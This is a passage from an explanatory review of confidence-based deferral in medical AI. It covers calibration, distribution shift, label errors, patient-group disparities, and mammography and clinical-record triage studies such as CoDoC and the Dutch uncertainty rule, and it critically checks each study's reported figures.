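This is also consistent with theory. In *AUC-based Selective Classification*, Pugnana and Ruggieri (2022) derive a range of scores that a model can withhold with no risk of lowering AUROC. The top of the range, as a percentile of all scores, is the AUROC multiplied by the share of patients without the disease. For the stroke category that is 0.856 × 0.92, or about the 79th percentile. In a calibrated model, the probability at that percentile cannot exceed about 0.38, because otherwise more than 8 per cent of patients would have the disease. The entropy rule starts withholding at 0.5, which is above the guaranteed range.

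Lechuga López and colleagues also point to calibration errors averaging 0.49 among patients who have a condition and 0.09 among those who do not. Grouping patients by their true condition can produce such a gap even in a calibrated model. For gastrointestinal bleeding, which about 7 per cent of the training patients had, the errors are 0.90 and 0.07. Giving every patient a 7 per cent probability would produce errors of 0.93 and 0.07.

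The study therefore does not establish that deferral left a higher error rate among the unreviewed predictions. A risk-coverage curve for each condition would show whether it did. The danger the study describes is still real, because in the stroke example every case the entropy rule sends for review is a false alarm, and none of the missed strokes are reviewed.

Upweighting strokes in training changes which patients the software defers first. If each stroke counts 11 times, the three probabilities become roughly 0.94, 0.31 and 0.10. The patients who had been at 0.04 now have the most uncertain predictions, so they go to experts first, and the selective AUROC rises although the model ranks patients exactly as before. In MedFuse, too, the selective AUROC rose while the AUROC on all cases hardly changed. In 100 reviews, experts would find 4 missed strokes with the new queue, compared with 40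 false alarms with the old one, so the new queue is better if a missed stroke does more than ten times the harm of a false alarm.

A hospital can set a separate review threshold for each condition and label to get this effect without distorting the probabilities. Sending every "no stroke" label with a probability above 0.02 to a clinician would take 400 reviews and find 16 strokes, or one in 25. Each of the last five strokes would take 100 reviews to find. Setting these thresholds also requires many known cases. For a condition that affects one patient in 1,000, the hospital would need about 50,000 records to get 50 positive cases.

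### Distribution shift

A model can also be confidently wrong because its inputs have changed. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Accuracy*, a large experiment on satellite images rather than medical ones. They attached simple classifiers to 16 pretrained image models and added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images. Average accuracy fell from 84 per cent on clean images to 34 per cent under moderate cloud and 15 per cent under the heaviest. Almost every model became overconfident, and the benefit of withholding the least confident tenth of predictions shrank to about zero.

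Some of that loss follows from the lower accuracy alone. At 84 per cent accuracy, withholding a tenth of the predictions can raise accuracy by up to 9 percentage points. At 15 per cent, even a perfect ranking gains less than 2 points. The study also reports how much each ranking's average residual error exceeds that of a perfect ranking. A rough calculation from its averages suggests that ranking by confidence closed about three quarters of the gap between a random order and a perfect one on clean images, half under moderate cloud and 30 per cent under the heaviest. Confidence was still somewhat informative, but no review queue can make up for a model that is wrong 85 per cent of the time. The hospital would need to switch the model off, and the confidence scores would give little warning that it had failed.

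Temperature scaling fitted on clean images did not improve calibration on cloudy ones. Among the models pretrained on satellite data, expected calibration error (ECE) went from 0.400 to 0.403. Ensembles of five classifiers improved calibration a little under moderate cloud, but made it worse for one model under the heaviest cloud.

In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two networks on chest X-rays from Stanford and tested them on X-rays from another hospital. For collapsed lung, the first network's AUROC fell from 0.914 at Stanford to 0.836 at the other hospital, and the second's fell from 0.935 to 0.810, although the Stanford figures rest on only 202 images. At the other hospital, the first network's ECE for collapsed lung was just 0.022, yet its wrong predictions had an average confidence of 0.83. Its ECE for fluid around the lung was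 0.181.

An average confidence of 0.83 on errors is compatible with good calibration. In the stroke example, a perfectly calibrated model has an average confidence of 0.73 on its errors. Zhang, Lam and colleagues also warn that temperature scaling fitted at Stanford raised confidence on errors in all four tests. The fitted temperatures were below 1, so confidence rose on correct predictions too. This would do harm only where a hospital uses a fixed confidence threshold, because more errors would exceed it.

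Their heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction, suggest one cause. The second network relied on the upper right lung in 15 of its 18 confident and correct detections of collapsed lung, and in all eight of its confident false alarms. It may have learned where collapsed lungs tended to appear in the Stanford images. If so, its confidence partly measures how closely a suspected collapse matches that location.

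Sometimes a model still ranks cases well at a new hospital, but its old cut-off no longer works. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two models on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them at Stanford and in Hanoi. At Stanford, one model still ranked X-rays for pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) with an AUROC above 0.82. But with the cut-off set at the NIH, its sensitivity fell from 42 per cent to under 1 per cent, and it flagged only one of 121 positive X-rays. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the opposite problem, in which models kept a sensitivity above 0.9 on outside data but their specificity fell close to zero, so they flagged almost everyone. The remedy for both problems is to reset the cut-off on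 local cases with known answers.

Even with the right cut-off, confidence was only modestly useful for identifying false flags. Chapagai and colleagues measured confidence as the distance between a finding's logit and the cut-off. Its AUROC for separating correct flags from false ones was between 0.61 and 0.69 across the three sites. In Hanoi, keeping the more confident half of one model's flags lowered the share that were false from 57 to 42 per cent.

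The same shift can affect models differently. *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models* compares three networks that outline tumours on liver scans. When the networks failed completely on outside data, two had average top probabilities of 0.41 to 0.46, low enough to put the scan at the front of a review queue. The third averaged about 0.98 while outlining the wrong structure.

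A model's uncertainty can still help identify its errors on unfamiliar data. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), a model that traces blood vessels in retinal images became less accurate on two unfamiliar datasets, but its uncertainty still distinguished wrong pixels from correct ones with AUROCs of 0.846 and 0.835, compared with 0.850 on familiar data. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* likewise reports that withholding uncertain predictions helped when imaging conditions changed. Vessel tracing may be a favourable task because its errors cluster at vessel edges, where high uncertainty is expected. However, Rabanser and Papernot (2025), whose tests in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* included cancer images from an unfamiliar hospital, conclude that the gap between actual and ideal selection grows as the shift gets worse.

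Language models are also affected by shift. In *MedBayes-Lite* (2025), models trained on one set of medical exam questions and tested on another made confident errors on about 21 per cent of the high-severity items. Adding a layer that adjusts confidence and withholds some answers cut this to nearly zero. The layer caught 97 to 99 per cent of wrong answers across the paper's tests, and 82 per cent of the answers it accepted in one test were right. If both figures describe the same test, the layer accepted at most about one answer in six, so most of the safety came from referring questions to people.

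### Detecting unfamiliar cases

An out-of-distribution detector is meant to catch distribution shift directly by measuring how far a case lies from the training data. It often uses the network's internal representation of the image instead of its softmax output. A hospital can send distant cases to a clinician regardless of the model's confidence.

A model can still be right about an unfamiliar case. *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025) tested eight ways of measuring uncertainty on fetal ultrasound images. Uncertainty from models trained to recognise the type of scanner was better at detecting changes in image characteristics, but worse at choosing which predictions of the anatomical view to withhold. A detector tuned to notice a new scanner may therefore fill the review queue with images that the diagnostic model reads correctly.

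Models can also be wrong on familiar-looking cases. Gröger, Weishaupt and colleagues (2026), in *Picking the Right Image to Classify*, studied skin photographs taken from different angles and distances and in different light. An outlier check would pass these ordinary photographs, yet two images of the same case got different predictions half the time on average. When a model was right on some of a case's photos and wrong on others, its confidence scores separated the right predictions from the wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.70.

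Always picking a correctly classified photo where one existed would have raised the F1 score by about 20 percentage points. Picking the photo with the most confident prediction raised it by 3.7 points, and adding a measure of distance from the training cases brought the gain to 4.4 points. Averaging the predictions from all the photos also raised the score by 4.4 points, and it doesn't require a detector.

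### Unreadable or missing input

Suppose a scanned referral letter gives a dose of 1.5 mg, the scanning software drops the decimal point, and a language model extracts "15 mg". The model copied its input correctly, so the token probability can be close to 1 even though the dose is wrong. The score measures how well the answer fits the text the model received.

Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, makes this argument about invoices, not medical records. GPT-4o extracted fields such as dates and tax numbers, and got about 27 per cent of the 267 test fields wrong. Kumar attributes many errors to faint or misread print that the model transcribed with high token probability, but did not measure separately how often this happened. The study compares several scores for telling right fields from wrong ones:

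| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.692 |
| Average token logprob | 0.705 |
| Agreement between five runs | 0.744 |
| Classifier trained on token statistics | 0.880 |
| Classifier trained on scan-quality signals | 0.896 |
| Classifier trained on all signals | 0.928 |

The table does not fully support Kumar's conclusion that document quality is a better guide than token probability. Most of the improvement over the average logprob came from training a classifier on fuller token statistics, such as the lowest token probability. With 267 fields, the further increase from 0.880 to 0.896 could easily be chance. Combining document quality with token statistics did help.

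The paper also reports 99.1 per cent accuracy when the system keeps the most confident 80 per cent of fields. That is impossible on this test set. Only 73 per cent of all fields were right, so even a perfect ranking would reach only 92 per cent at that coverage. The abstract gives the 99.1 per cent figure for the "top confidence band", which must be a smaller group.

The system reads each document twice with different prompts, an approach that could transfer to clinical documents. With the first prompt, it extracts each field in turn and tends to produce a value even when the field is absent. With the second, it lists whatever values the document contains and tends to miss inconspicuous ones. A value that appears only in the first reading is suspect. Adding the second reading raised the AUROC from 0.911 to 0.928.

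Hospitals can add simpler checks, such as measuring the sharpness of the scan, letting the model answer "not stated", and confirming that an extracted value appears in the source text. The last check would catch invented values but not the misread dose, because "15 mg" appears in the scanned text. Missing information needs a separate rule, because token scores barely changed when Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues withheld patients' histories. Software can send every case with an empty history to a clinician, but it cannot easily detect when a completed history omits the fact that matters.

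### Wrong reference labels

Some of the model's apparent confident errors are mistakes in the reference labels. Researchers often use software to extract X-ray labels from written reports, and both the software and the reports can be wrong. Suppose the model is truly wrong on 7 of the 700 high-band reports, and 2 per cent of the reference labels are wrong. The test will then show about 21 errors, but the model will have been right in two thirds of them. Label mistakes make up a larger share of the apparent errors where the model is most accurate, so they distort the measured error rate most in the high-confidence band.

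Chapagai and colleagues found a hint of this in real data. Their models were trained on report-based labels but did better on images from Hanoi than on the NIH's own test images. For one model, average AUROC over the shared findings was 0.829 on the NIH images and 0.893 on the Hanoi images. The researchers consider this consistent with better labels in Hanoi, where five radiologists had agreed on each answer. Differences between the patients could also have contributed.

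Wrong labels do more damage when the model learns from them. Zhang, Lam and colleagues prepared their training data using a common practice that counts a finding as absent if it is not mentioned in the report and as present if it is described as uncertain. If radiologists at a hospital seldom mention a collapsed lung that everyone already knows about, a model can learn to classify such images as normal with high confidence. Those predictions would count as correct on a test set labeled the same way.

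The usual remedy is to have experts re-read the cases where a confident prediction disagrees with the reference label. This corrects wrong labels that made correct predictions look like errors, but it misses cases where the model and the label are both wrong. It can also overstate the model's accuracy, because the corrections can only turn apparent errors into correct answers. The experts should also re-read some cases where the model and the label agree, without seeing either one.

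### Patient groups

Deferral can widen the difference in error rates between groups of patients. Suppose a model makes 900 predictions for group A and 100 for group B, which was poorly represented in its training data:

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors, high confidence | 12 of 600 | 12 of 60 | 24 of 660 |
| Errors, low confidence | 78 of 300 | 8 of 40 | 86 of 340 |
| Error rate before review | 10% | 20% | 11% |
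| Residual error after review of low-confidence cases | 2% | 20% | 3.6% |

Under the policy, the ratio of group B's error rate to group A's grows from two to ten because the confidence score provides no information about errors in group B. The policy still looks like a success overall.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones et al., 2020) showed that deferring low-confidence predictions can improve average accuracy while a group falls behind, and called this an "insidious failure mode." It also found that deferral can work well for models that are equally accurate across groups before any predictions are deferred.

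Some later clinical results bear on the problem indirectly. In the Ugandan epilepsy study by Rajesh and colleagues, the same threshold left a higher disagreement rate in one cohort than in the other. The skin-photo result is more encouraging, because confidence was most informative (AUROC 0.70) on photos from patients in sub-Saharan Africa with medium to dark skin. However, Gröger and colleagues trained the final classifier on other patients from the same collection, so the result does not show how well confidence works for a group missing from the training data.

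A hospital can measure residual error separately for each group and give a group its own threshold. In the example, no threshold would lower group B's residual error, because its predictions are wrong 20 per cent of the time at every level of confidence. Clinicians would have to review all 100 cases until a better model was available. Such problems are also hard to detect in small samples. If 12 of 60 predictions are wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 32 per cent.

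### Ensembles and second models

The remaining remedies compare several models' answers. An ensemble averages the probabilities from models trained separately on the same task. When the models disagree, the average moves towards an even split and the case moves up the review queue. Rabanser and Papernot found that ensembles improved the ranking on a set of everyday photographs, while temperature scaling did not help close the gap to ideal selection.

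*Causal Uncertainty-Decomposed Ensemble Learning for Confounding-Aware Skin Cancer Detection in Dermoscopic Images* reports that deferring the most uncertain 10 per cent of images raised accuracy from 89.7 per cent on all images to 93.2 per cent on the rest. Deferring 20 per cent raised it to 95.1 per cent. For every 1,000 images, the first 100 reviews would cover about 42 errors and the next 100 about 22. About 39 errors would remain among the other 800 images, including some made with high confidence.

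Members of an ensemble usually learn from the same data, so they can share its gaps. A second model from another developer, trained on other data, is more likely to make different mistakes. Its value depends almost entirely on how different they are. Suppose a second model is also wrong on 3 per cent of the 700 high-band reports, and clinicians review every report on which the two disagree:

| Errors the models share | Reports they disagree on | Errors found | Errors left |
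|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 of 21 (independent errors) | about 41 | about 20 | about 1 |
| 15 of 21 | 12 | 6 | 15 |

If the errors are independent, reviewers will find a mistake in half of the extra cases, a higher rate than in the low-confidence band. But models with different designs can still fail on the same cases. The three liver-tumour networks failed on the same outside scans, and tumour size mattered more than network type. A hospital should therefore count shared errors on its own cases before it pays for a second model.

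Heat maps are a second signal that is easier to obtain, since they come from the same model, but they have done worse. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether errors were more common when the map showed the model relying less on the chest itself. Adding this measure to confidence made no meaningful difference to error detection for one model. For the other, the relation reversed between hospitals. Maps concentrated on the chest were slightly more common with wrong flags at the NIH and with correct flags in Hanoi, so a detector fitted at the NIH did worse in Hanoi than confidence-based signals alone.

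## Tests on medical images

According to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, and the software company Vara estimates that about 97 per cent of the images are normal. If a model could reliably identify the exams it reads as well as radiologists do, these programmes could save much of that work. Researchers have mostly tested this idea on past exams with known outcomes.

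### AI that decides only when it is certain

In August 2025, Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center published a test of this kind in the journal *Radiology*. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) reports that they used 41,469 exams from 15,522 women in the Dutch national screening programme, taken in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018. Screening had found 332 cancers in these women, and doctors had diagnosed another 34 between screening rounds, known as interval cancers.

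The team's AI model marks suspicious regions in the images, estimates how likely each region is to be malignant, and combines the results into a malignancy score from 1 to 100 for the whole exam. *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy*, a summary on HealthManagement.org, reports that the researchers compared eight measures of the model's uncertainty about the regions. Some used Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and compares the outputs. Others came directly from the malignancy probability. Each measure covered either the most suspicious region or all the regions.

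Under this strategy, two radiologists read every exam whose uncertainty is above one threshold, whatever its malignancy score. The AI decides on the other exams alone. It recalls the woman for further tests if her malignancy score is above a second threshold, and otherwise classes the exam as normal.

The researchers split the women into two equal groups. They used the first group to find the thresholds that sent the fewest exams to radiologists without lowering cancer detection or raising recalls, then tested those thresholds on the second. Three of the eight measures let the AI take over some exams while keeping screening performance steady. The best measure was the entropy of the most suspicious region's mean malignancy probability.

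| Strategy | Exams radiologists read | Recalls per 1,000 | Cancers found per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists read everything | 100% | 23.9 | 6.7 |
| AI decides when certain | 61.9% | 23.6 | 6.6 |
| AI clears only the lowest malignancy scores | 91.1% | similar | similar |
| AI decides everything | 0% | 52.8 | similar |

The AI was certain about 38 per cent of the exams and handled those alone. Its AUROC for cancer was 0.96 on those exams, compared with 0.87 on the uncertain ones. Cancer was about as common in the certain group (9.8 per 1,000) as in the uncertain group (8.6 per 1,000), so the certain group was not simply made up of healthy women. The AI alone would have recalled most of the women with cancer in the certain group.

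When the researchers set the AI to have the same false alarm rate as the two radiologists, it found 85.4 per cent of the cancers in the certain group, while the radiologists found 88.9 per cent. The difference was not statistically significant, but the test half had only about 77 cancers in that group, too few to rule out a real gap.

The published detection rates are also hard to reconcile with the cancer count, because 332 cancers in 41,469 exams would be 8.0 per 1,000. The comparison between strategies still holds if the researchers counted cancers the same way for each.

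Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain score, so under this strategy radiologists would read a larger share of their exams. Among the women with cancer, tumour size and cancer type did not differ clearly between the two groups.

### Why malignancy and uncertainty differ

The malignancy score rises with the likelihood of cancer, whereas entropy is low at both ends of the scale. RSNA gives three examples of women with cancer whom the AI would not have recalled:

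| Age | Malignancy score | Uncertainty | Result under the hybrid strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 30 | 0.57 | AI clears the exam and misses the cancer |
| 67 | 40 | 0.86 | Radiologists read it and recall her |
| 63 | 44 | 0.98 | Radiologists read it and recall her |

The 52-year-old had the only screen-detected cancer that the hybrid strategy would have missed because of a confident AI decision. It was a ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread beyond the milk ducts. The first radiologist saw nothing suspicious, the second did, and arbitration led to her recall.

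These uncertainty values are consistent with a scale on which a malignancy probability of 0.5 scores 1. On that scale, 0.57, 0.86 and 0.98 correspond to probabilities of about 0.13, 0.28 and 0.42 for the most suspicious region. The uncertainty threshold must lie between 0.57 and 0.86, so the rule amounts to two cut-offs on that probability. The lower cut-off is between 0.13 and 0.28, and the AI clears exams below it. The upper cut-off is one minus the lower, which puts it between 0.72 and 0.87, and the AI's uncertainty is equally low for exams above it. Radiologists read the exams between the two cut-offs.

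Verboom told RSNA that the malignancy score is not always a good guide to certainty, because deep networks tend to be overconfident. Yet the best-performing measure is calculated from a malignancy probability, and the more elaborate measures did no better. *Estimating deep learning model uncertainty*, an earlier study by Verboom, Kroes and colleagues, also examined the entropy of an average output, alongside the variance between runs of a randomly altered network.

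Some of the uncertainty rule's advantage over the rule that clears only the lowest malignancy scores may come from being able to recall women without a radiologist, not from ranking exams better. The lowest-score rule never recalls a woman without a radiologist, so it cannot find a cancer that radiologists missed, and every screen-detected cancer among the exams it clears lowers its detection rate. The uncertainty rule can offset a cancer it misses by recalling a woman with cancer whom radiologists had cleared.

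The AI would make 19 per cent of the recall decisions without a radiologist. Verboom noted that most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and suggested that radiologists could also review the exams the AI marks for recall. They would then review only about 4.5 more exams per 1,000 (19 per cent of 23.6 recalls).

The researchers applied the rule to past exams from one screening unit with one manufacturer's machines, so no patient's care changed. They assumed that radiologists would read the deferred exams as they had before. They did not measure reading time, so reading 38 per cent fewer exams may save less than 38 per cent of the hours, especially if uncertain exams take longer. Verboom told AJMC (2025) that the numbers would probably not apply directly to the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each exam.

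### Learning where clinicians do better

An earlier system, CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), uses clinicians' past readings to decide which exams they should see. Google researchers published it in *Nature Medicine* in July 2023. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, a preprint by Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), describes the method.

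For each past case, CoDoC needs the AI's disease score from 0 to 1, the clinician's reading, and the true outcome, for example from a biopsy. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) explains that CoDoC needs neither the images nor access to the AI model's inner workings. A hospital could therefore add it to a commercial product that it cannot modify.

CoDoC estimates, for each score, whether the AI or the clinicians are more often right, and defers cases to the clinicians at the scores where they do better. The hospital can set how much weight missed disease gets relative to false alarms. CoDoC tends to defer cases with middling scores and accept the AI's answer when the score is high or low. This is a form of learning to defer, but it uses only the AI's score to tell cases apart.

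Cancers are rare, so many cut-offs can fit the past cases equally well, and some will do badly on new patients. CoDoC chooses among them by smoothing its estimates across cases with similar scores. Dvijotham and Cemgil write that training typically takes a few hundred examples, but a few hundred ordinary screening exams would contain only two or three cancers. For the British mammograms, the team fitted the system on 12,169 cases, including 243 cancers.

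The British test used past exams from 25,856 women at two screening centres. Biopsies had confirmed cancer in 414 of them within 39 months.

| Who decides | Cancers found | Women without cancer correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers, with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

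The main claim is that CoDoC produced 25 per cent fewer false positives than double reading, while missing the same number of cancers and reducing clinicians' work by 66 per cent. The preprint's table implies a smaller reduction in false positives of about 21 per cent, from 3.9 to 3.1 per cent of women without cancer.

With the other setting, CoDoC found more cancers but raised the false-positive rate by about a quarter, from 3.9 to 4.9 per cent. Dvijotham and colleagues count this as "non-inferior" because their test allowed the rate to rise by up to five percentage points. That margin is generous for a rate that started below 4 per cent.

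The team also tried CoDoC with five commercial products that check chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. CoDoC reduced false positives by 5 to 15 per cent for three of them. For the other two, the researchers found that no deferral rule based on the product's score could have significantly improved the results. A hospital would need to test whether such a rule helps with its own product, since the scores may not show which predictions need expert review.

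All these results come from simulations on historical data. When CoDoC deferred a case, the simulation used the decision clinicians had made years earlier, so it assumed they would decide the same way in the new workflow.

### Sorting by cancer risk instead

In March 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a prospective study led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot in Córdoba, Spain, which tested AI on exams from a working screening programme. The AI sorted mammograms by cancer risk, not by uncertainty. The AI strategy classed low-risk exams as normal without a radiologist reading them. Two radiologists read all the others with AI support, including those for which the model predicted cancer with high confidence.

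| AI's cancer score | Dutch uncertainty rule | CoDoC's usual pattern | Córdoba risk rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | AI clears | AI clears | AI clears |
| Middle | Two radiologists read | Clinicians read | Two radiologists read, with AI support |
| Very high | AI recalls | AI recalls | Two radiologists read, with AI support |

Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports on a study of 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024, which used ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara 1.7 AI. Compared with double reading without AI, the AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6 per cent. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women and recalls rose from 4.8 to 5.5 per cent, or roughly 31 more cancers and 220 more recalls.

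Diagnostic Imaging (2026) notes that the study used a paired design. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* states that every exam went through both standard double reading and the AI strategy, so radiologists read the low-risk mammograms too, as part of the standard arm. The study measured what the AI strategy would have decided for current patients, who did not depend on it alone.

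Leaving exams unread cannot find more cancers, so the extra detections must have come from how radiologists read the remaining third with AI support. Total detection could therefore rise even if some cancers were missed among the exams that the AI cleared. A programme considering leaving such exams unread needs a separate count of those missed cancers.

The gain also depended on the type of scan. On the 17,333 standard digital mammograms, the detection rate rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and the recall rate by 1.3 percentage points. On the 13,968 tomosynthesis exams, which build a layered image of the breast, detection and recall rates stayed about the same. The workload fell by about two thirds for both types of scan.

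Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, report on a retrospective Norwegian study of 30,724 tomosynthesis exams. Sending only the high-risk exams to a radiologist could cut reading by about 70 per cent and would miss 2.7 per cent of the cancers that screening had found. The Dutch risk-only rule could clear only 9 per cent of exams, but it used a different model and had to keep detection at the level of double reading. The two results do not show whether sorting by risk or by uncertainty works better.

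A stricter limit on missed cancers greatly reduces the number of exams that AI can clear. In *TRUST*, Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) trained a model specifically to dismiss normal mammograms. During training, they repeatedly recalculated the cut-off for dismissal and penalised the model for cancers that scored close to that cut-off. With a cut-off meant to send 98 per cent of cancers to radiologists, the model dismissed 20 per cent of exams in a Canadian collection and 14 per cent in an American and Australian one. When trained on the second collection and tested on the first, it dismissed 13 per cent. These tests also used past exams.

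A cut-off that works on old exams may need adjustment before clinical use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past British mammograms, then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without affecting care. The new cases differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to recalibrate the cut-off.

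In September 2026 Vara announced EU certification for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. Vara says the certification is based on PRAIM, a study of 463,094 women in Germany. But The Next Web points out that PRAIM tested radiologists reading with AI support and did not test leaving exams to AI alone.

### Uncertainty as advice to radiologists

Software can also show radiologists when its prediction is unreliable, without removing any exams from their list. Researchers including Manisha Bahl of Massachusetts General Hospital presented such a system at the RSNA conference that ended on December 3, 2026. It places each mammogram in one of three zones. The AI's positive predictions are reliable in the "rule-in" zone, and its negative predictions are reliable in the "rule-out" zone. In the uncertain zone, the software suggests that radiologists rely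 on their own assessment.

Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports these results:

| How the mammograms were read | Cancers found | "Normal" readings that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| With standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| With AI that shows its uncertainty | 95% | 94.6% |

The article's summary line gives the last sensitivity figure as 93 per cent. False alarms and overall AUROC did not differ significantly between the methods.

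These are large gains, but the test set must have contained a much higher share of cancers than ordinary screening does. Fewer than one in 100 women in a screening programme has cancer, so nearly all "normal" readings are right even if the reader misses many cancers. In this study, a third of the unassisted "normal" readings were wrong. The study may also have been small. The three sensitivities exactly match finding 37, 44 and 57 cancers in 60 readings, and Bahl called for larger reader studies. Hall does not describe how the software calculates its uncertainty, so the result cannot be attributed to entropy or any other particular score.

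### Abstention on chest X-rays

*Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms* (Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues, 2025) tested entropy as a measure of confidence on public collections of chest X-rays. Its model checks for an enlarged heart, fluid around the lung, oedema and consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces. The model withholds a prediction if the entropy exceeds a threshold tuned on separate images. The experiment used X-rays that were already labelled, and no radiologist read the withheld cases.

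The results on X-rays from the NIH were mostly disappointing:

| Finding | Predictions withheld | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 25% | 0.687 | 0.709 |
| Fluid around the lung | 46% | 0.809 | 0.786 |
| Oedema | 29% | 0.691 | 0.679 |
| Consolidation | 43% | 0.733 | 0.680 |

On MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, AUROC rose for all four findings, but by no more than about 0.005. The model withheld at most 3 per cent of predictions because the thresholds were close to maximum entropy. With a threshold of 0.69, used for three of the findings, the model withholds only predictions with a probability between about 0.46 and 0.54.

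As in the Ugandan epilepsy study, the workload at a given threshold varied between groups of patients. An entropy threshold of 0.58 withheld 16 per cent of predictions for an enlarged heart on the Spanish PadChest collection and 25 per cent on the NIH images.

The preprint concludes that entropy gave the best average AUROC, 0.83 compared with 0.79 for the model without abstention. However, the mean of the four figures behind that average is only 0.80, and the AUROC for consolidation fell from 0.87 to 0.77. The rule for whole images is also risky because it accepts an image if the model is confident about at least one finding. A confident "no oedema" could therefore let an uncertain prediction about consolidation through without review.

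As in the intensive-care tests by Lechuga López and colleagues, a lower AUROC after deferral does not necessarily mean more errors. A revised version of the chest X-ray study instead uses balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of positive and negative cases that the model gets right. According to ApartsinProjects' *Selective Multipathology Chest X-Ray Classification via Rejection Mechanisms* (2026), the team's summary of the revision, withholding 30 per cent of predictions raised balanced accuracy on the NIH images by 0.04 to 0.09. The benefit also appeared on the other two collections and with a separately trained model.

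*AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (Yesil, 2026) reports slightly higher gains of 0.07 to 0.09 for the version published in *Scientific Reports*, with a 25 to 36 per cent reduction in balanced error. These figures imply that the error started at roughly 0.25 to 0.28 and was still about 0.16 to 0.21 after abstention. Entropy identified many of the mistakes, but this model would be far too inaccurate for the other 70 per cent of its predictions to go unreviewed.

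Models that read both images and text have similar trouble when their input is poor. *Answer, Clarify, or Abstain* tested four medical models on chest X-rays, CT scans and retinal photographs. The researchers corrupted the images or the text, or paired images with the wrong text. Accuracy dropped sharply, and entropy was only weakly related to whether an answer was right.

On cleaner data, reviewing a few predictions can catch a good share of the errors. In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, a model of this type classified 1,000 test scans and got 34 wrong. A rule that combined several warning signs withheld 18 predictions, 12 of which were errors. The error rate fell from 3.4 per cent across all the scans to 2.2 per cent among the 982 predictions the rule accepted, which included the other 22 errors.

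## Tests on clinical text and patient records

Much of the information in patient records is free text. To use it in research, hospitals pay trained abstractors to read the records and copy facts into a database. Confidence-based review can reduce that work. A model extracts a value from the notes for a field such as "tumour stage", and software gives the value a confidence score. Values with high scores go straight into the database. For the rest, an abstractor fills in the field from the record.

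### Two thresholds for a chart

In 2022, researchers tested this workflow on pathology reports from Stanford Hospital. They used logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weights for the words and short phrases in a report and converts the total to a probability. Each of their four models classified reports by one yes-or-no question, such as whether the patient had a primary glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour.

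Each model had two thresholds. A probability below the lower one became "no", one above the upper became "yes", and anything in between went to an abstractor. To set the thresholds, the researchers asked seven clinicians and abstractors how many charts they would read by hand to avoid one mistake. Excluding one outlier, their answers averaged 13.5 charts to avoid a wrong "yes" and 8 to avoid a wrong "no". Software then tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair with the lowest total penalty, counting each manual review as 1.

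If the probabilities are calibrated, Chow's rule gives the thresholds directly. Let *p* be the probability of "yes". A "no" should stand without review when 8 × *p* is below 1, which means *p* is under 0.125. A "yes" should stand without review when 13.5 × (1 − *p*) is below 1, which means *p* is over 0.926. The threshold for "yes" is stricter because the people surveyed considered including the wrong patient worse than missing the right one.

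The glioblastoma model sent 43 per cent of charts to abstractors. Among the charts it labelled itself, 98 per cent of the "yes" labels and 91 per cent of the "no" labels were right. For a model with a single threshold that labelled every chart, the figures were 89 and 88 per cent. The 9 per cent error rate among the unread "no" labels is within the 12.5 per cent that the survey answers imply is acceptable.

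The other three models, which identified operations for rectal cancer, sent only 5 to 10 per cent of charts to abstractors. Those results may be optimistic because the researchers split the 601 charts, which came from 298 patients, into training and test sets by chart. Charts from the same patient could therefore appear in both sets.

### A threshold for each kind of finding

A model may extract some types of information from a radiology report much more reliably than others, so *RadAnnotate* (Shetty, Goldman and Filkov, 2026) sets a separate confidence threshold for each type. It uses RadGraph, a public collection of chest X-ray reports with expert labels for four types: anatomy ("lungs"), findings that are definitely present ("effusion"), findings that are definitely absent ("no consolidation") and uncertain findings ("possible edema").

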